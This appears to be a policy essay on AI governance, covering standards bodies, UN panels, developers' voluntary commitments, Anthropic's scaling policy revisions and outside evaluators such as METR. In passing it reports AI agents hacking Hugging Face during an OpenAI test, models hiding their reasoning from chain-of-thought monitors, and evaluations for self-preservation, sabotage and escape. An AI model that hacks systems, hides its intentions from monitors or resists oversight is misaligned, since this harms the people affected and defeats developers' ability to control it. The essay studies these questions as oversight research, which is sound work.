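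According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the ban came after Amazon's chief executive passed on a tip from an Amazon researcher about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on sale for months. Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it, which looks more like submission to power than recognition of authority. The government also acted on information from a company that sells AI, although it had its own institute to test such models.

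### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Standards organisations have a more secure position than the testing institutes, because laws and contracts can refer to their standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, in which countries vote through their national standards bodies. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage the risks of AI. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies, as Anthropic did in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's management system, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

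Nobody has to follow an ISO/IEC standard unless a law or contract requires it. European standards can gain legal effect in a different way:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard that covers certain requirements of a law.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
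4. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

If the AI Act requires a recruitment system to be accurate and a published standard specifies how to measure accuracy, a company can still use its own method, but it must persuade the authorities that the method is just as good. Most companies will prefer the standard because it is cheaper and safer. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised that such standards come close to being law, and ruled in a 2024 case about toy safety that the public must have free access to them.

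In Green's terms, JTC 21's authority is delegated. If it fails to deliver standards, the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. Its first standards mainly cover high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, rather than the dangers of frontier models.

The standards missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, before legislators agreed on the final text of the AI Act. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard addresses risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have long specified how strong a cable must be, but they have much less experience of specifying when a system discriminates unfairly. The work also relied on volunteers who had to reach consensus. In October 2025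 CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to skip the final vote on drafts that had already passed an earlier one. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Critics say industry dominates the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Standards bodies usually respond that anyone can take part through a national body, that national bodies, not individual companies, vote, and that drafts go out for public comment. European law also supports participation by trade unions, consumer groups and environmental organisations.

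This defence is only partly convincing. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while a small charity usually cannot, so a formally open process may still favour industry. But a membership count does not prove that industry got what it wanted. Microsoft and a small German software firm are both companies but may want opposite things, and one persistent expert can have more influence on a clause than ten people who rarely speak. Comparing successive drafts to see whose amendments survived would provide better evidence.

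### Scientific reports and the United Nations

International bodies have even less control over developers. They differ in who takes part and what they may conclude.

| | Who takes part | Who has stayed out or objected | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by about 30 governments and several international organisations | The United States, which did not endorse the 2026 edition | What the science shows, without recommending policies |
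| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The United States and Paraguay, which voted against appointing its members | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" findings on civilian AI |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups | The United States, which calls it overreach | A summary by the chairs, which binds nobody |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | All other countries | Whatever both governments agree to |

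Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Government representatives comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. China and the United States both had representatives on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The American government commented on drafts of the second edition a year later but declined to endorse the final text, according to Bengio. Endorsement never obliged a government to act on the findings, but without American support Bengio could no longer say that the two leading AI powers had endorsed the same account of the risks.

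The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader and more formal mandate. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel summarises existing research once a year and may not tell governments what to do. In its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (July 2026), it warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The report's call for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, noted in Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, is already close to a recommendation. McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026) argues that no panel with this mandate could stay out of politics,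 because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice.

The designers of the UN's AI panel had to decide whether governments should approve its findings. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. Their approval makes it awkward for them to reject the conclusions later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted some link between governments and the new panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The panel ended up largely independent and can report every year, but governments do not commit themselves to its findings by approving them. Its independence from industry is less certain, since four of its 40 members hold their main posts at large American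 technology companies.

The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the members and opposed them, calling the panel "a significant overreach". The result was 117 to 2, with two abstentions, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members are not in the count. The earlier lack of a vote was therefore poor evidence that every government accepted the panel. The 117 votes show that most governments wanted the panel to exist, or did not want to be seen opposing it, but not that any of them will change a law because of its findings.

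Attendance figures likewise do not show what delegates accepted. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, attracted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. The lower figure is probably the number that sent delegations and the higher one the number entitled to take part. A government can attend to support a new institution, to weaken it, or to find out what others are planning.

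The chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The next chairs must try to find "common understandings" around a second meeting in May 2027. The General Assembly can then reconsider the mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

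### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Apart from the name, the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical. The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to report incidents to each other.

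On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and the details of the incident channel were still undecided, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

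The two governments have much more power over the leading developers than the UN does, so even a modest understanding between them could matter more than a long report. But the announced terms do not allow either side to inspect the other's models or judge its conduct, so each would have to report on itself. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's servers during a test, Washington would have to admit it to a rival that might suspect a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could prevent that misunderstanding, which is the best argument for the channel. The channel would not help if the developer had not noticed the break-in or had not told its own government.

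## Developers' promises to police themselves and each other

Frontier developers began promising to restrain themselves before the first testing institutes opened. Governments encouraged several of these promises, and in September 2026 the American president signed one alongside the companies. The promises cover much of what regulators now ask for, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection against model theft. But in nearly every case, the company that makes the promise also decides whether it has kept it.

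| Promise | Made by | Who can declare a breach | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, from July 2023 | 16 companies | Nobody named | No penalty |
| Developers' own safety frameworks, from September 2023 | Each company for itself | The company | Correction inside the company; since 2026, possibly a lawsuit by California's attorney general |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Nobody named | No penalty |
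| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Each company's own team, outside auditor and board committee | The company fixes the problem |

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until laws on the same subjects came into force.

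The text ran to three pages and created no way of monitoring the companies. It included "protecting children" without explaining what would count as doing so. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left in place the commitments that Biden's administration had obtained.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

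The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

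These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, but the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The distinction matters most for the security of model weights, where a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% for this commitment in their summary and 23% in their tables, because Palantir has zero in the summary and full marks in the tables.

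High scores can mislead too. Companies that make no images or sound got full marks on the four questions about labelling such content, which gave them as many points as Apple earned on all 30 questions. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

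The two scorers gave the same answer in only 76% of the 480 cases, partly because the commitments were so vague. If two members of one research team disagree this often, a company accused of a breach will usually be able to defend itself. Meta, for instance, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody was responsible for choosing between them.

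Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to what each company does, and public reports on how companies have kept them. Anthropic already publishes a page that lists its promises alongside its actions. The page makes the company easier to check, but gives only Anthropic's own view of whether it has complied.

### The Frontier Model Forum and Seoul

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes safety guidance and helps members share information about risks, but it does not grade members or rule on breaches. INPO's influence over nuclear operators came largely from its grades. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing a new body to test models before release, which suggests that the Forum was not doing this.

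The Forum's six members took the top six places in the study, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. This is weak evidence that membership improves conduct. The members are large developers to which the commitments apply most directly, while some of the other companies barely develop models. The scoring also favoured members, because a company could earn a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and most companies that earned it did so through the Frontier Model Forum.

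The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a wider range of signatories, including Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Mistral AI from France. They mainly required each company to publish a safety framework and set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, so two companies could both comply while one accepted a danger that the other considered intolerable. An outsider could notice a missing document, as critics did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would find it much harder to show that a company had set its threshold too high.

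### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) had published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the previous September. The policy borrowed from biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for laboratories handling more dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed the models of the time at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed an early ability to act and copy itself without human help. It would then need stronger protection against theft and misuse.

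In its capability scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government's support for such policies, describes this promise as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic also ruled out treating a model as less dangerous because competitors had released equally dangerous ones, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

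For the first year, Anthropic checked its own compliance. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) still lists the shortfalls it reported in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that the risk was minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders would probably never have discovered the three-day delay, so Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But the company was judging its own breach of a rule it had written, and it then relaxed that rule.

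The changes of 2025 were more controversial. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels. On 14 May it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick the model into helping. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

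Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had broken one of its oldest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and denied that the company could change its commitments at will. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold it to account. Anthropic also said its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had included detailed tests for warning signs. It added that Anthropic's main list of versions did not mention dropping the promise, although a linked document did.

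Anthropic gave plausible reasons for both changes. But it made the changes shortly before releasing a model that the old rules would have covered, so outsiders could not tell whether it had corrected a bad standard or lowered one it was about to miss. An independent judge could have examined the evidence and approved the changes. The board's approval was less reassuring because the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

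### Version 3.0

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

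Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive. Second, the American government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, because the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting models against the most capable states would probably require government help. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

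The company also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful ones carried on. Its remaining promises to delay therefore depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it matches them.

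Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. The second condition is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had four such competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 24% chance that all four met it. Anthropic would also have to know that they had, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

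The new policy also partly allows the excuse that Anthropic rejected in 2023. The company may now justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, but it must then publish the comparison and get approval from both its board and the trust.

Version 3.0 added some checks in return. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and grades itself against a public list of safety goals. The new version also retains an earlier promise to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether Anthropic follows its procedures. An outsider must examine the substance of a risk report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met, and said in February that its models did not yet require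 such a review.

In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation founded in Oxford, welcomes the reports but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about limits than to keep commitments on paper that it would not follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Both points seem right. A promise that a developer expects to break gives competitors and the public false confidence, but Anthropic's admission also shows every other developer that the best-known promise to pause was negotiable.

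Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by July, and not all of them loosened it. In April it said it might pause even when the policy did not require it to, and it gave the trust power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the staff entitled to fully unredacted risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the need to protect sensitive information.

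Conditional promises make sense under Hadfield and Weingast's model, where a buyer joins a boycott only if it expects others to join. But the buyers in that model can rely on a common judge. Anthropic has to assess its competitors from outside, and they have to take its word about its own conduct. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

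### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text asks developers of frontier models to set up four layers of control:

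1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord specifies who should check a developer more precisely than the 2023 commitments did. But Business Standard points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. It also contains no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

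Listed companies organise their financial reporting in a similar way, but since Enron's collapse a public body has also inspected their auditors and can punish bad ones. The accord has no equivalent body. An AI auditor who reports a serious fault to the board committee has done everything the accord requires, even if the committee then does nothing.

The accord also shows that developers prefer to enforce standards themselves. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission can take into account when setting fines. In the United States, President Trump endorsed self-enforcement, telling reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll that month did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

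Seventeen days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

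The accord includes outside evaluation but not a slower pace. Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must stay ahead of China. Coordination would be the hardest of Amodei's steps for companies to take by themselves. Each would need to know that the others had slowed down, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products could break competition law. A government could solve both problems by inspecting the companies and authorising the agreement, but that would go well beyond self-policing.

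### Rivals as examiners

Developers can also check each other. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests each had run on the other's public models. They looked for flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and abilities that could undermine safety tests. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could examine the model itself.

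According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially about misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but did less well when testers tried to trick them into bypassing their safety training.

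The developers' reviews of each other were more informative than Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen a month after Enron's bankruptcy, because each developer published weaknesses in its competitor's products. They also had expertise that many outside evaluators lack. But little depended on the results. The models were already on sale, and by the time the companies published, each had released a newer model that it described as improved. Neither company had agreed to withdraw or delay anything if the other found a serious fault.

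A test before release would be more useful but much harder to arrange. Trade secrets and mutual leniency would be problems, as in any peer review among a few large firms, and the examiner could also profit by recommending a delay.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think developers promote safety rules to protect their own business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would serve its interests.

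Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say. He saw a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks expected gradual progress in a competitive market, while Clark thought that AI might learn to improve itself and that developers were "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand."

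Sincerity does not fully answer the charge, because a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. Anthropic already employs people to test models and write safety reports, so a law requiring such work would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor starting from nothing. The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried, but objects that when a safety-minded company builds advanced AI, it makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to do so.

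The content of the rules is better evidence about regulatory capture than anyone's motives. California's law does more to protect large developers from strict rules than from new competitors. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with large revenues, so it spares the small competitors that a capture strategy would aim to burden. In its policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to protect smaller developers from unnecessary costs. But California lets each large developer write its own safety framework, so companies like Anthropic keep considerable control over the standard they must meet.

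### From promises to laws

The best defence of these promises is that they gave legislators something to copy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the ideas behind them helped shape the laws in California and New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the resemblance is clear, since both laws and the Code now call for large developers to have a written framework for managing catastrophic risks.

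Developers can also make and change promises faster than legislatures can pass laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A company can try a rule, find that it does not work and replace it before a legislature has finished its hearings. Anthropic learned that its ASL-3 safeguards were affordable and that its capability thresholds were too ambiguous. If a legislature had written the 2023 thresholds into law, courts might now be trying to decide whether a model had crossed one when even its developer could not tell.

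But the laws copied the format of the promises more than their strictest terms. California requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but not to promise a pause. Less than two months after that law took effect, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic also complies with the law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than through the policy that helped inspire the law.

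Developers can revise their own promises, which makes the promises useful as experiments but unreliable as safeguards. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish it until the day it takes effect. To weaken California's law, a developer would have to persuade the legislature to pass a bill, which opponents could argue against before it passed.

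## Outside evaluators let in by the developers

Developers that judge their own promises have trouble convincing others, so several have let outsiders examine their models. The best known of these evaluators, METR, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, where it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people concluded that METR had audited the two models, but METR wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, that it had only run "informal pilots of what an audit might involve".

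METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release a model. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation that METR could not train the model further, which might have revealed hidden abilities, and never had the final version.

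METR mainly aimed to develop the science of testing, and it was content for governments or other groups to do the auditing. The correction also protected its reputation. If GPT-4 had later caused serious harm, people who thought METR had approved the model would have blamed it for a decision it had no part in. METR has since gained much more access and some freedom to publish, but it still has no formal influence over whether a developer releases a model.

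### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of a report on whether two of its models might sabotage the company's work or escape its control. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the two months of questions and revisions that followed. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to spot bad intentions, but a model may learn to hide them if training penalises what it writes there. Anthropic first replied that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

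An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

METR could verify only some of what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had done only one interview when it published. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication. METR says the company changed nothing, but a developer has little reason to change a review that agrees with it.

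METR's later work is better evidence of its independence. METR (2026) found in May that the section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's sample and questions were too weak to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

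Other developers were also becoming more open. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than outside evaluators had previously had. But the terms did not improve steadily. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Lawyers may need to check such a post for trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation.

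### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit for Wijk and colleagues. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, which OpenAI had selected. On the last visit they received a broader set of 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. They expanded and revised their report significantly after each return visit, so its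 quality depended on OpenAI's willingness to let them come back.

METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, and by the third visit it had raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. The three investigators still had far too much material to read themselves, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

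The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The investigators could examine what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. They therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

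According to The Decoder, METR had said that independent investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators eventually saw most of the relevant records and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The agreement also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

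OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. For example, the investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Wijk and colleagues also admitted worrying that they might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. This concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Few evaluators are so candid, but all face this problem as long as access is voluntary. An evaluator that embarrasses one developer may lose access to that company and make others less willing to let it in.

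### Who controls what evaluators publish

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, as The Indian Express reported. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

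Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, though it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted only confidential information, did not seek approval over full reports, and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

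OpenAI's description does not match some of its earlier agreements. In June it required METR to get its approval for a post on GPT-5.6 Sol. That summer, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions. Both agreements came before the September pledges, so OpenAI may have changed its practice since.

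Developers have good reason to keep training details secret, because they could be very valuable to a competitor. But the same details may be essential evidence of danger. If an evaluator concludes that training taught a model to hide its reasoning, readers cannot assess that conclusion without knowing something about the training.

### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warning that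 developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The three researchers wrote in their open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

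OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns and said it remained committed to embedded evaluators.

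OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private, and outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Whichever is right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure what they may tell an evaluator and will probably say less. A written rule on what staff may share would reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic has gone some way towards one by encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

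### The terms of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic added METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for analysing what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training. The table compares the six arrangements as the companies and evaluators have described them. "Unclear" marks points that remain uncertain from these descriptions.

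| | Who pays | Access | Staff and duration | Who sets the scope | Who can block or redact publication | Other business ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic, for now | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | Unclear | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September; Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | Accenture helps customers deploy AI and will evaluate other developers |
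| Anthropic and METR | METR, from its own funds | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Six people; duration unclear | METR chooses its methods and criteria | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR can publicly question redactions | Free use of models |
| OpenAI and METR | METR, from its own funds | Saved versions and records of one training run | Unclear | Both agree on the run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI normally redacts confidential information | Free use of models |
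| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Unclear | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Six people, four months | Both agree on four claims to test | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Earlier tests for OpenAI |
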